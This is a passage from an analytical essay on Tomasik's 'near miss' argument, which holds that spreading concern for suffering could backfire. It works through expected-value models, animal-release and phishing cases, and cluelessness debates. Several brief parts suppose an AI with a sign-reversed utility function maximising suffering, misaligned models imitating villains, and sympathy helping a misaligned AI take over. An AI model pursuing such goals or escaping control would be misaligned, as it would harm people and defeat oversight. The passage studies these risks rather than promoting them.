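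Some buyers are following a rule that no longer fits the circumstances. "Free caged animals" was good advice when the cages held animals that somebody was about to eat. Once sellers know that people will pay to free animals, following that advice gives them a reason to cage more. Martin Gilbert told Scientific American that releasing captive animals is a good and understandable thing to do, but that sometimes "it creates a trade purely for demand for animals in cages". These buyers still have the goal they were taught, but the market has made their way of pursuing it harmful.

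Others don't know enough about the animals. In National Geographic, Hall (2017) describes a conservation worker who came across a group at a temple in eastern China about to put a large turtle into a shallow moat. She thought it was probably a sea turtle and would probably die there.

Some buyers may also have a slightly different goal from the start. According to 凤凰网, Tibetan Buddhist teachers hold that anyone who thinks about how many animals he has freed today has already lost sight of the ritual's purpose. Animals are easier to count than compassion, so people can start to measure merit by the number they free. The Thaiger's *Temple criticised for releasing catfish into Thai river* reports that a temple released two tonnes of catfish in June 2026, and that critics feared the fish would wipe out native species. One of the temple's monks replied that intention decides whether an act earns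 merit. By that standard, harm to the native fish doesn't take the merit away. But the monk also thanked his critics and wanted somebody to educate other temples and the fish sellers.

A film showing nets and dead sparrows might persuade a buyer who wants to help birds to stop, but it would give much less reason to one who wants merit and believes that good intentions are enough to earn it. Only the second buyer closely fits Tomasik's definition, because he has adopted a goal close to compassion rather than compassion itself.

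### One missing word

In March 2016, Russian hackers posing as Google emailed John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and told him to change his password. His chief of staff forwarded the email to Charles Delavan, who worked on the campaign's computers. Delavan answered that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta needed to change his password immediately. Somebody clicked on the link, and the hackers got about 60,000 emails, according to a New York Times passage quoted in emptywheel's *The NYT’s Legitimate Email Detail*.

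Delavan told the Times that he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik uses this account and points out that either a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm, and that only an almost perfect reply could have the opposite of the intended effect. Of the human cases, this one is closest to SignFlip, because a single negation separates the warning from the endorsement.

The real events may fit less well. Delavan later told Slate (2016) that the Times had the wording wrong, and that he had meant to write "not a legitimate email" but left out "not". Slate's reporter wanted to believe him but wasn't sure. The reply didn't warn anyone against clicking on the link, and it repeated the fraudulent email's instructions almost word for word. If the hackers had fooled Delavan, he passed on exactly what he believed, so the message didn't change on the way and the case is an ordinary mistake.

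His reply also gave good advice: it linked to Google's real security page and recommended two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Morris (2016), in *The Simple Phishing Attack That May Have Unleashed Clinton’s Email Troubles*, notes that following this advice might have prevented the hack. Instead, the fraudulent link was clicked twice. So the harm required both an error in the reply and an error in how people acted on it.

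Delavan's almost correct reply was probably worse than nonsense, but it is less clear that it was worse than silence, which is the baseline in Tomasik's definition. Gibberish would probably have made the chief of staff write back and ask what Delavan meant. If Delavan had never answered, somebody might have grown impatient and clicked on the link anyway.

Everyone on the campaign wanted to keep the account safe, so the damage didn't require a change in anyone's values. An advocate seldom depends on one word in this way, because her audience hears the message many times, in different words and from different people, and can ask her about anything that sounds odd. A line in a computer program that specifies a goal might never be restated or questioned.

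### Chicken in place of beef

An advocate can also do harm by appealing to a more popular value close to her own. Suppose someone who cares about farmed animals hands out leaflets on how beef affects the climate, because she thinks her neighbours worry more about the climate than about cows. If a cow provides roughly 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken 2 kilograms, a family that replaces 50 kilograms of beef a year with the same weight of chicken spares a fifth of a cow, but 25 chickens die.

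Suppose an advocate's leaflets persuade a hundred families to give up beef, and 99 of them eat beans instead while one eats chicken. Each year, the change spares 20 cows and kills 25 chickens. If the advocate counts every animal equally, she has done harm, even though 99 of the families did what she hoped. If she counts one cow as much as ten chickens, she has saved the equivalent of 200 chickens and killed 25, and the leaflets would do harm only if more than eight families in a hundred switched to chicken.

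These families understood the advocate correctly, since chicken is better for the climate than beef. The advocate changed the goal before she spoke to them, when she replaced "spare animals" with "eat less beef". To judge a real campaign of this kind, she would have to find out what people ate instead of beef.

### The cases nobody collects

Tomasik chose his examples because they fit his definition, so they can show that near misses happen but not how often. Cases that turn out well are rarely written about, such as when a person hears a talk on animal suffering, adopts a shelter dog and looks after it well. Estimating how often near misses happen would require a list of moral campaigns compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

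Harmful expressions of concern aren't always rare. Scientific American mentions a 1999 study in Taipei in which 29.5% of 1,000 people said they had released animals at some point. But the figure leaves out other things these people may have done out of the same compassion, such as eating less meat or feeding strays. It also includes any releases that may have been harmless, such as buying a fish from a restaurant tank and putting it back in a suitable river.

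Tomasik himself presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes. In support of this view, Baumann points out that most people care little about farmed animals, but even that small amount of concern has led to basic welfare laws and to the stunning of animals before slaughter. He thinks these measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise happen, although he still considers factory farming horrific. Neither has measured the good against the harm. Still, stunning is routine in a very large industry, whereas critics of concern for animals have to rely on cases like the bird trade, which serves a much smaller market.

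Tomasik doesn't think this balance has to hold in the future. He suggests that in some futuristic near misses, the possible harm from caring about suffering could far exceed the possible benefit. Human history can't settle this, because no one has yet had the power to shape a whole galaxy.

### How far human values drift

We can crudely picture a near-miss AI as human values plus random noise. Tomasik asks why we shouldn't fear future generations just as much, since their values will also drift from ours. He thinks human drift is somewhat dangerous, but probably less so than a near-miss AI, because human brains are alike and share instincts that rule out the worst changes. Anthony and Briana disagree completely about forests, but both would pull a drowning dog out of a river. Baumann similarly says that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites and that nobody wants to minimize total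 welfare.

Tomasik then gives examples that should make us less confident in these instincts. He notes that for centuries many Christians and Muslims have believed that a perfectly good God is right to torture most of humanity forever for not belonging to the right religion. He worries about what would happen if such values became more popular among the world's elites. Plenty of believers reject this doctrine, and those who accept it usually leave the punishment to God. But their acceptance of it shows that people with normal human instincts can approve of unlimited suffering if they regard it as just.

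His other example is vengeance. In 2017 and 2018, he saw many progressives online enjoying the personal misfortunes of people in the Trump administration. He admits he occasionally has such feelings and says they are usually harmless.

Vengeance is a particular problem for advocates because it can grow out of concern. Someone who learns to care about beaten dogs may start to hate the people who beat them and want those people to suffer. If the advocate wanted less suffering for everyone, her convert now opposes some suffering and welcomes the rest. This is a milder error than a reversed sign, since the convert still wants to protect the dogs and is angry at only a few people. The error would matter more if the convert could punish those people without limit.

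Tomasik still finds it plausible that human values will keep improving for at least the next few decades. He expects traditional religious teachings to lose followers in the long run as education spreads, though with many ups and downs.

People can also notice and correct mistakes, as some have done with animal release. In 2021, the Tibet branch of the Buddhist Association of China asked believers to release only native fish and to lower them gently into the water. Two years later, eleven government bodies in Tibet banned the release of bullfrogs, turtles and other foreign species, 凤凰网 reports. The Singapore Buddhist Federation now discourages releasing animals, according to The Straits Times' *Every three steps, one bow* (2026). Such correction could also help with AI if AI develops gradually and no single system takes over. But Tomasik thinks the human cases suggest that near misses might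 be worrying even then, and he calls for more work on how they would happen.

The largest measured improvement may have had little to do with compassion. At the Yuen Po Bird Market in Hong Kong, researchers counted an average of 7,736 birds for release per visit in 2004 and 2005. Kadoorie Farm and Botanic Garden counted 1,470 per visit in 2008 and 2009, a fall of 81%. Environmental groups had been advising against releases for years, partly for the birds' sake. But between the two surveys, bird flu appeared in wild birds across the city and in the market, which closed for over two weeks, and the government warned that releasing birds was a health risk. Kadoorie Farm and Botanic Garden thinks these events probably contributed to the fall. If so, the birds benefited because the practice that harmed them also endangered humans. The creatures in MisconfiguredMinds wouldn't pose that danger, so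 somebody would have to notice their misery and want to end it for the creatures' sake.

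## Estimating the expected value

Tomasik thinks spreading one's values is often good on average, since an advocate gains a great deal if future people and AIs care about what she cares about. He also presumes that concern for animals does more good than harm today. But he thinks the expected value of advocacy depends on whether the advocate wants more of something rare or less of it.

Suppose an advocate loves paperclips, which people will use for a few more decades, after which the future will contain hardly any. An AI that adopts her values with the sign reversed would get rid of the few paperclips there would have been, while one that adopts them correctly would fill galaxies with paperclips. Suppose also that the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the paperclips it could hold. Even if her campaign had a 99% chance of producing the reversed AI and a 1% chance of producing the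 right one, the expected gain would be about ten thousand times the expected loss.

An advocate who wants less suffering is in the opposite position. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could hold, she can remove at most that millionth, while a reversed AI would add nearly all the rest.

### A threshold of one in a million

Tomasik uses these figures in a calculation he calls simplistic. In his SignFlip scenario, an AI minimizes the right utility function and would produce as much suffering as possible. If the default outcome contains a millionth as much suffering, values that oppose suffering do more harm than good once they create more than a one-in-a-million chance of SignFlip.

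A formula makes it easier to see what the threshold depends on. Tomasik doesn't give one, so this formula and the later ones extend his arithmetic, using invented numbers.

- d is the suffering that the future would contain without the value, as a share of the maximum.
- r is the share of that suffering that the value removes if it works.
- q is the chance that adopting the value leads to the maximum.

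Expected suffering is d without the value and q + (1 − q) × d × (1 − r) with it. When d is small, the value increases expected suffering if q exceeds about r × d. If d is 10<sup>−6</sup> and r is 1, this threshold is Tomasik's one in a million. But people who oppose suffering are unlikely to remove all of it. If they remove 30%, r is 0.3 and the threshold falls to 3 in 10 million.

### Reversals that would have happened anyway

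This calculation counts all the suffering in SignFlip against the advocate. But most people already oppose suffering, so an AI that learned human values would have learned to oppose it without her help. If the sign of those values were reversed, much of the suffering would have happened anyway, so only the suffering her advocacy added counts against her.

Let p be the chance of a reversal, which is now the same with or without her campaign. Let g be the suffering that the campaign adds to a reversed future, as a share of the maximum. The default d now covers only futures without a reversal.

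| | Suffering if the sign is reversed (chance p) | Suffering if it isn't (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the campaign | 1 − g | d |
| With the campaign | 1 | d × (1 − r) |
| Change | g more | r × d less |

The campaign does harm if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × r × d. With d at 10<sup>−6</sup>, g at 0.1 and r at 0.3, p has to exceed about 3 in a million, ten times the previous threshold.

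The size of g depends on how unusual the value is. In the earlier example, the insect advocate's campaign made the reversed future a thousand times worse by her standards, so g is 0.999 and the threshold is again about 3 in 10 million. For someone who campaigns against torturing people, g is close to zero, because a reversed AI would torture people whether or not he campaigned. If g is exactly zero, his campaign can't do harm in this model, however likely a reversal is. But r may also be small for him, because most people already agree with him. The threshold depends on the ratio of r to g, so halving both doesn't change it.

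A campaign might also make a reversal more likely, for instance by persuading engineers to write a precise description of suffering into an AI's goal. This is much more dangerous than worsening a reversal that would have happened anyway, because each extra reversal adds almost the maximum harm. With r at 0.3, raising the chance of a reversal by 3 in 10 million would cancel the campaign's benefits.

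These calculations matter even for advocates with very little influence, as most have. An advocate who achieves only a thousandth of the effect described in the table removes a thousandth as much suffering from an ordinary future and adds a thousandth as much to a reversed one. The expected benefit and harm shrink by the same factor, so her small influence makes the overall expected effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

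This assumes that effects are proportional to influence, which they may not be. In the insect example, modest success made no difference to a reversed AI, because it switched from humans to insects only once insects had enough weight. Modest success could still have won insects some legal protection in an ordinary future, so a small campaign would have been good, while a very large one might have been terrible. But an advocate doesn't know how much weight would cause the switch, and each new convert has some chance of triggering it. Averaging over that uncertainty makes the expected harm closer to proportional to influence.

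The benefits may not be proportional to the number of converts either. Future owners of digital minds might use them mainly as tools. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*) think that owners could avoid most of the suffering of these minds while keeping most of their productivity. A little concern for the minds could therefore prevent most of their suffering. If this is right, the first converts do most of the good, and later ones may add more risk than benefit.

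### Misses that fall short of the worst outcome

Most near misses would be far less bad than SignFlip. To cover the milder ones, let a success be worth 1 and a miss be worth −L. The campaign then does harm if the share of misses exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + L).

| Harm of a miss (L), if a success is worth 1 | Break-even share of misses |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999,999 | one in a million |

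The top row matches the classical utilitarian's scores of +100 for a happy mind and −10 for a botched one. The bottom row is Tomasik's calculation, in which a success removes one millionth of the maximum and a reversal adds the other 999,999 millionths.

Attempts that change nothing don't affect the comparison. If L is 9, one miss cancels nine successes, whether the advocate spoke to ten people or ten thousand to get those results. If Anthony wins over a hundred ordinary conservationists for every person like Briana, his campaign does harm by his standards only if each person like her clears more than a hundred times as much forest as the average conservationist saves.

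A campaign can also miss in several ways. Suppose one has an 89.9% chance of success, which gains 1, a 10% chance of a mild miss, which loses 5, and a 0.1% chance of a severe miss, which loses 1,000. The expected gain is 0.899 and the expected losses are 0.5 and 1, for a total of about −0.6. Without the severe miss, the total would be about +0.4. Because the severe miss determines whether the total is positive or negative, the advocate would need to know whether its probability is really one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

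Some people would rather ignore such small probabilities. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann (2021) says that the answer to this question determines how far to accept "Pascalian" wagers about the future going very badly. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. If the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering, Baumann thinks it is worth studying specific scenarios and how to prevent them. If they don't, he thinks people should look for strategies that help in many futures.

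One argument that the worst outcomes dominate the expected value is that wars and natural disasters have fat-tailed distributions, meaning that a few extreme events cause much of the total harm. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* answers that future suffering could have a fat-tailed distribution without most of the expected suffering coming from a few sources. For example, suppose there are a hundred possible kinds of catastrophe, all equally likely and equally severe on average. Afterwards, one of them may turn out to have caused nearly all the suffering, but beforehand each accounts for only 1% of the expected total. So even if SignFlip is the worst thing that could happen, it doesn't follow that an advocate should base her decision on it.

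### Comparing moral theories

An advocate whose exact values are risky to spread might consider spreading different ones. Switching between classical and negative utilitarianism wouldn't help in SignFlip, because both have the same worst outcome. Tomasik suggests that "positive utilitarianism", which counts happiness but not suffering, would be safer there.

| Theory that the AI learns | Sign correct, minds well made | SignFlip | MisconfiguredMinds |
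|---|---|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism | As little suffering as possible | As much suffering as possible | No attempt to fill the universe with happy minds |
| Classical utilitarianism | A universe full of happy minds | As much suffering as possible | A universe full of badly made minds |
| Positive utilitarianism | A universe full of happy minds | As little happiness as possible | A universe full of badly made minds |

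So the safest theory depends on the scenario. Negative utilitarianism avoids MisconfiguredMinds but gives no protection in SignFlip. Positive utilitarianism does the reverse.

Positive utilitarianism would have a serious drawback even if nothing went wrong. If frightened workers built happy minds slightly faster than calm workers did, an AI that gave suffering no weight would frighten its workers unless their fear reduced total happiness.

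The threshold also depends on the advocate's own theory, which determines how much a success is worth to her. If she were a classical utilitarian and a successful AI would create enough happiness to balance the suffering in SignFlip, then L would be 1, and reversals would have to be as common as successes before the gamble became bad. If she counted suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, the threshold would be about 9%. If she counted happiness and suffering equally but the AI created only a hundredth as much happiness, it would be about 1%. The one-in-a-million threshold therefore applies to people who give happiness almost no weight, or who expect a success to create hardly any.

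This may explain some of the disagreement about how worrying near misses are. In an "ask me anything" session with Baumann on the EA Forum, a participant reported that most suffering-focused people they knew accepted that AI-powered space colonization has a small chance of creating futures full of happiness. According to the participant, these people also accepted that this chance dominates the expected value of the future on many moral views, but they didn't hold those moral views themselves.

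A classical utilitarian can count this happiness as a benefit of advocacy only if the advocacy makes it more likely. Teaching people to prevent suffering might not make it more likely, and could make it less likely if it convinced them that an empty universe would be fine. She would then have to add that loss to the risk of a reversal.

### Where the numbers could come from

Tomasik hedges his figure for default suffering with "perhaps" and "say", and doesn't derive it. Multiplying three guesses can give a similar figure, 10<sup>−6</sup>. A future civilization might use 1% of its resources on minds, 10% of those minds might suffer, and each of those might suffer a thousandth as much as a mind designed for misery could with the same resources.

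Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason for making the last factor small. Any suffering in a mind optimized for work is a side effect. They point out that a human body spends only about 20% of its energy on the brain, a fraction of that on conscious experience, and a fraction of that on peak experiences. They suggest that minds designed to feel as much as possible might be orders of magnitude more efficient at it.

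If each of the three guesses could be ten times too high or too low, d could be anywhere from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup>. With g at 0.1 and r at 0.3, the threshold that the chance of a reversal has to exceed would then be between 3 in a billion and 3 in a thousand.

The default is also an average over many futures, so rare bad ones can raise it a lot. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a cruel regime produces 1% of the maximum would add 10<sup>−5</sup>, ten times Tomasik's figure. An advocate who expects a worse future without her efforts therefore has more reason to spread concern for suffering, because doing so could prevent more suffering.

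Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a partly reassuring argument about p, the chance of a reversal. They call future agents' preferences "parallel" to ours if the agents want what we would want after ideal reflection, "anti-parallel" if they see value exactly where we see disvalue, and "orthogonal" if they care about things that are neutral to us. They think future preferences are much more likely to be parallel or orthogonal than anti-parallel, because the space of possible preferences is vast and very little of it is exactly opposed to ours. For example, we might conclude after reflection that a certain kind of being should be free. Future agents might easily not care about those beings, but it would be very surprising if they particularly wanted them to be unfree.

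This is a good reason to expect few reversals from values that drift at random. But it doesn't change the probability of SignFlip, because a minus sign turns V directly into −V, however many other utility functions there are.

They also acknowledge that orthogonal preferences can lead to opposite actions. For example, conservationists and people concerned about wild animals may disagree about clearing habitat, as Anthony and Briana do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is far more room for compromise in such cases than between true opposites, for example by changing nature so that animals suffer less. They also warn that their argument is weaker for people with very unusual moral views, because future agents may sometimes do the opposite of what those people want.

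To estimate the probability of a sign error, one could multiply the chances of the steps leading to it. For example, there might be a 10% chance that a single AI with an explicit utility function comes to control the future, a 1% chance that somebody reverses the function's sign, a 1% chance that nobody notices during testing, and a 10% chance that nobody can stop the AI afterwards. The product is 1 in a million, which is below the threshold of 3 in a million. If any one of the four guesses is ten times too low, the correct product is 10 in a million, which is above the threshold.

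Nobody has data that would settle these guesses. The 2019 accident at OpenAI shows that programmers do reverse signs by mistake, but nobody knows how many similar training runs went right.

The earlier evidence that misaligned language models imitate villains suggests a smaller g. If a reversed AI did the same, and a campaign increased the suffering the AI caused by only a ten-thousandth of the maximum, then p would have to exceed about 3 in a thousand. But an AI that imitates a villain may be much more likely than a true minimizer, so the risk isn't necessarily acceptable.

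### When the numbers are too vague

So a campaign for an unusual value may look good on one set of reasonable guesses and bad on another. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues against the usual advice to settle on a best guess and act on it. His argument applies to anyone who tries to do good impartially, counting the welfare of everyone affected, however distant. It rests on "unawareness", meaning that people haven't thought of many of the possible consequences of their actions and can describe the rest only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe of paperclips and one in which humans keep 1% of the reachable universe.

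He proposes that people calculate an action's expected value under every set of probabilities that their evidence allows. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every set. If neither is better, the two are incomparable unless their expected values are equal under every set.

In the reversal model, if the evidence allows any p from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, and the threshold is 3 in a million, then neither the campaign nor silence is better, and they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a small bonus, such as one lobster that the campaign was sure to save, would make the campaign better. When two actions are incomparable, a bonus that small usually doesn't make either one better.

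DiGiovanni illustrates his rule with research on AI control, which aims to prevent an AI from doing harm even if its goals are bad. He imagines four kinds of future and guesses how the research would change their probabilities.

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI takes over and colonizes space | −2 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
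| Benevolent humans do so | +1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans do so | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The two guesses differ only in the value of the benevolent future, but that difference is enough to make the research harmful. He says he made up the numbers, and that their arbitrariness is his point, because nobody has a reason to choose narrower ranges.

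Another of his examples is moral advocacy for the welfare of digital minds. It could prevent atrocities against AIs and make AIs and humans more willing to cooperate. But it could also weaken the measures people use to control AI, or help a misaligned AI win enough sympathy to take over. He doesn't think anyone can honestly weigh these effects precisely enough to say whether the advocacy is good overall.

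He also asks what people should infer when they discover a new way for their work to backfire. In the near-miss argument, for example, an advocate who hears about SignFlip for the first time has learned of one unexpected danger and may reasonably suspect others. But there may be undiscovered benefits as well, and the possibilities people notice aren't a fair sample. Those who like to act may think mostly of ways their projects could help, while those who fear causing harm may think mostly of ways their projects could fail. People also spend more time on ideas they find interesting, such as a cosmic ray that ruins the universe.

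*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) argues that not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is different from knowing that its expected value is zero. Ignorance about the overall balance of unknown effects therefore doesn't support the common reply that they cancel out. Discovering a new consequence should also change people's beliefs about the ones they haven't discovered, and the effects won't keep cancelling out exactly.

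Others think a best guess only has to be slightly better than chance to be worth following. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that people's guesses about the total consequences of their actions meet even that standard. Nobody has checked a prediction about the moral value of a colonized galaxy against the outcome, as forecasters can with the weather. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes in his 2025 essay, doubt that any plausible amount of vagueness would undermine the case for work on AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

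Under his rule, one very pessimistic guess at the probabilities is enough to make a campaign incomparable with doing nothing, so somebody has to make the difficult decision of which guesses are too far-fetched to count. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition about his argument, objects that it is unclear when a person's understanding is too coarse for her to trust her best guess. DiGiovanni answers a similar objection by saying that this happens when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The SignFlip calculation seems to meet that condition, because a tenfold change in any of several invented numbers can reverse the result.

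*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another entry, agrees that cluelessness is a serious challenge but argues that people should begin with the reasons for and against particular actions. A person can have a good reason to stop a cook from boiling a lobster alive without estimating the welfare of the universe. The debate is still open. *Announcing*, the competition's launch post (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique strong enough to move the debate.

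DiGiovanni thinks impartial altruism gives no guidance about which action to choose, but that people can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion. He adds that what an altruist should do depends on where she thinks his argument fails. If she still believes in best guesses, she should try to include every strange consideration, which for an advocate would include near misses. If she would rather set aside the consequences she is clueless about, which he calls "bracketing", she should arguably work on problems with nearer and clearer effects. He considers bracketing relatively promising and devoted *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) to it.

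### Acting without an answer

Vinding is more optimistic that people can find good strategies. In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (2022), he compares the problem to chess. Players can't predict how a game will unfold, but they know they shouldn't lose pieces without good reason. Politicians and engineers also follow useful rules of thumb in situations they can't predict in detail. He accepts that uncertainty grows when the aim is to help all sentient beings over a very long time, but thinks some strategies remain fairly robust, including promoting concern for suffering, building up the movement to reduce suffering, and promoting cooperation.

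Chess players trust their rules because people have played millions of games and seen who won. Nobody has seen how the future of even one galaxy turned out, so there is less reason to trust a rule about spreading concern for suffering. Tomasik's calculation also casts doubt on this very rule. Losing a queen is nearly always bad for a player, but more concern for suffering could be very good in an ordinary future and very bad in a reversed one. Vinding is right, though, that hesitation can do harm. If p is well below the threshold, an advocate who stays silent because of SignFlip allows suffering that she could have prevented.

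*Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* accepts DiGiovanni's conclusion for the sake of argument and asks what would follow. Someone might be 95% convinced that all consequences matter equally and 5% convinced that she should attend to the consequences she can realistically assess. If the first view leaves her clueless, it recommends nothing, so she can follow the second even though she gives it little weight. The paper also offers toy models in which distant consequences count for less. In one, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years.

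DiGiovanni objected in the comments that there are many ways to limit the consequences one considers, and they may lead to different conclusions. A donation to the Humane Slaughter Association might help farmed animals soon, but it might also raise the price of meat and eventually increase the suffering of wild animals. The donation would look good if the donor counted only the early enough consequences, but it might look bad if they also counted later ones. He thinks any weights given to these different limits would be arbitrary, which would make the donor clueless again.

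A time limit also wouldn't necessarily help with near misses. If a reversed AI appeared within a century, much of the harm would fall inside Vinding's 700 years. A shorter future reduces the suffering a near miss could cause, but it also reduces the default amount, so the ratio between them might hardly change. Considering only consequences that people can realistically assess would make a bigger difference, because it would probably exclude SignFlip.

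*A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding's follow-up, offers another reason to act. He imagines a general who could immediately stop his soldiers from torturing people, but who has no idea whether this would be good in the long run. A compassionate person would stop them anyway. Likewise, he thinks it is more virtuous to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, whatever the ultimate consequences. He still doubts that people really are clueless, and treats virtue as a fallback in case other approaches give no guidance.

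These are good reasons to help someone who is suffering now. They are less useful to an advocate deciding whether to make insects matter more to a future AI, since a compassionate person could reasonably do it or refrain. She also can't use them to work out whether her campaign has a positive expected value by her own standards. At most, she can use them to decide what to do if she can't find out.

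Tomasik reaches no overall verdict. He suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive, at least among people who can research such questions further, and he notes that wider concern in society helps produce more of these researchers.

The reversal model partly supports this view. With g at 0.1, a reversed future contains 90% of the maximum suffering without the campaign and 100% with it. If the campaign recruits researchers who make a reversal 10% less likely, the expected suffering from reversals stays the same and the campaign keeps all its benefits in ordinary futures, so it does good however likely a reversal is. The advocate for insects has g at 0.999, so her recruits would have to make a reversal 99.9% less likely for the same result.

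Tomasik is less sure about explicitly specifying concern for suffering in an advanced AI. If the AI worked as intended, it would have a direct reason to prevent suffering, but if the specification were reversed, the AI would aim to cause suffering.

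## Estimating whether the influence lasts and what it provokes

These calculations assume that an advocate's influence lasts until somebody acts on it, and that nobody organises against her. If her converts lose interest within a year, she has little effect, good or bad. If she creates more opponents than supporters, she may make things worse even if every convert understood her perfectly.

### Tomasik's case for spreading a rare value

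In a 2013 essay, written at least five years before his essay on near misses, Tomasik argued that people with unusual values can often do more good by spreading them than by preventing human extinction. His example is Bob, who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. In *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, a forum thread about the 2013 essay, Tomasik said he cared more about preventing awful experiences and was only explaining what people who also cared a lot about pleasure should promote.

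His model uses these quantities:

- P is the chance that humans survive and colonize space.
- N is the number of people competing to shape that future, and U is the number of them who want utilitronium. Each has an equal chance of getting their way, so the chance of utilitronium is U/N.
- X is the percentage by which Bob could raise P if he worked on preventing extinction.
- Y is the percentage by which he could raise U if he worked on advocacy.
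- E is the value of a colonized universe without utilitronium, on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and one full of utilitronium is worth 1.

If E is zero, the expected value of the future is P × U/N. Bob can raise P by X% or U/N by Y%, so he should choose whichever percentage is larger. Tomasik expects X to be tiny because almost everyone wants humanity to survive, governments will spend billions on it, and much of the risk is beyond anyone's control. He thinks an organization with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to raise P by 0.1%, but he finds it plausible that one of the same size could raise the number of utilitronium supporters by 1%, 5% or 10%.

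Y can be large because the view is rare. If the view has 5,000 supporters, recruiting 500 more increases their number by 10%. If it has 50 million, recruiting even 50,000 more increases their number by only 0.1%, and advocacy loses its advantage.

Other futures may be worth something to Bob as well. Preventing extinction then gains about X × P × (U/N + E), while advocacy still gains about Y × P × U/N. Dividing the first by the second gives

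(X/Y) × (1 + E ÷ (U/N))

In Tomasik's example, U/N is 10<sup>−5</sup> and E is 10<sup>−4</sup>, so E is ten times U/N and the ratio is 11X/Y. If X is 0.1%, advocacy is more valuable than preventing extinction when Y is above 1.1%. Bob has 5,000 supporters among the 500 million people competing to shape the future, so he needs to recruit only 55 more. Tomasik thinks X/Y might be 1/1000 or lower. At 1/1000, advocacy would be about 90 times as valuable.

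None of the quantities in this model can be negative, so in the model, Bob's campaign can't do harm. The worst possible future is an empty universe, worth 0. A universe full of badly made, miserable minds would have to score below 0, which the model doesn't allow.

We can add one by letting recruits bring about futures worth some average value v instead of 1. If the share of recruits who misunderstand Bob exceeds the break-even rate of misses, v is negative. Suppose v is −0.1, Y is 10%, X is 0.1% and E is zero. Bob's campaign then does ten times as much harm as his work on extinction would have done good. Advocacy for a rare view has a large effect per dollar, whether good or bad, as with the campaign for insects in SignFlip.

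A rare view may also be hard to spread accurately. In the forum thread, one participant suggested avoiding the word "utilitronium" with most audiences and instead describing human minds on cheap computers enjoying entertainment or sex. He admitted that this was only the closest idea ordinary people might find desirable. An advocate who took this advice might recruit more people, but they would support a different goal.

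### The cost of competing

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013), an AI researcher, replied to Tomasik two months later. He finds it far-fetched that altruists could change society's long-term values, but his main objection is that such a change wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. He estimated that convincing another 10% of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values.

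This discount would reduce the benefit of each recruit in Tomasik's model by at least a factor of ten. The ratio would rise from 11X/Y to 110X/Y, and Bob would need 550 recruits instead of 55 to do better than his work on extinction. He might still be able to recruit that many. The discount would also reduce the harm from a near miss by the same factor, so it can change which project is better for Bob but not whether advocacy is good or bad by his values.

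His other argument, as Baumann summarises it, is that other groups will respond to our advocacy by spreading opposing values, and the net change will be zero. The groups could have spent that effort on something they all wanted.

For example, suppose one group wants a future full of happy minds and another wants one full of wild nature. Each can afford either a recruitment campaign or a contribution to a project they both value, such as preventing a war. These invented scores are for the first group, and the second group is in the same position.

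| | Second group campaigns | Second group contributes |
|---|---|---|
| **First group campaigns** | 0 | 3 |
| **First group contributes** | −2 | 2 |

The first group scores higher by campaigning, whatever the second group does. The same is true for the second, so both campaign and score 0, although both would have scored 2 if neither had campaigned. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which campaigning is "defection".

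In this example, whether a campaign does harm depends on how the other group reacts. If the other group would have contributed but campaigns in response, the first group's score falls from 2 to 0. If the other group was going to campaign anyway, holding back would have hurt the first group.

Tomasik considered a similar problem in his original essay: if everyone promoted pet values, nobody would be left to prevent extinction. He answered that one person's choice has little influence on what others do. Even if nine friends copied Bob, the loss would be only ten times his own small contribution. Tomasik initially resisted Christiano's arguments, but later added a note disagreeing with his essay insofar as it encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas with many players. He wrote that he had underestimated the strategic value of compromise. He thinks everyone should welcome efforts to help people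 discover what they care about through arguments and thought experiments.

Baumann accepts part of Christiano's argument but not his conclusion. He thinks that widening the moral circle harms hardly anyone, even by the values of people who disagree with it. Pure promotion of one's values is zero-sum only if the values are completely opposed, which altruistic values almost never are. He also points out that people with different politics already promote their own views and then bargain in a parliament, which isn't ideal but works to some extent. Because the groups will meet again, each has a reason to cooperate now so that the other will cooperate later.

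Values can conflict without being exact opposites. For example, classical and negative utilitarians disagree about whether to fill an empty galaxy with minds. If they bargained early enough, they might agree on fewer minds and very strong protections against suffering. They might lose the chance to make that bargain if each side tried to recruit enough people to decide the question alone.

### Three assumptions behind advocacy

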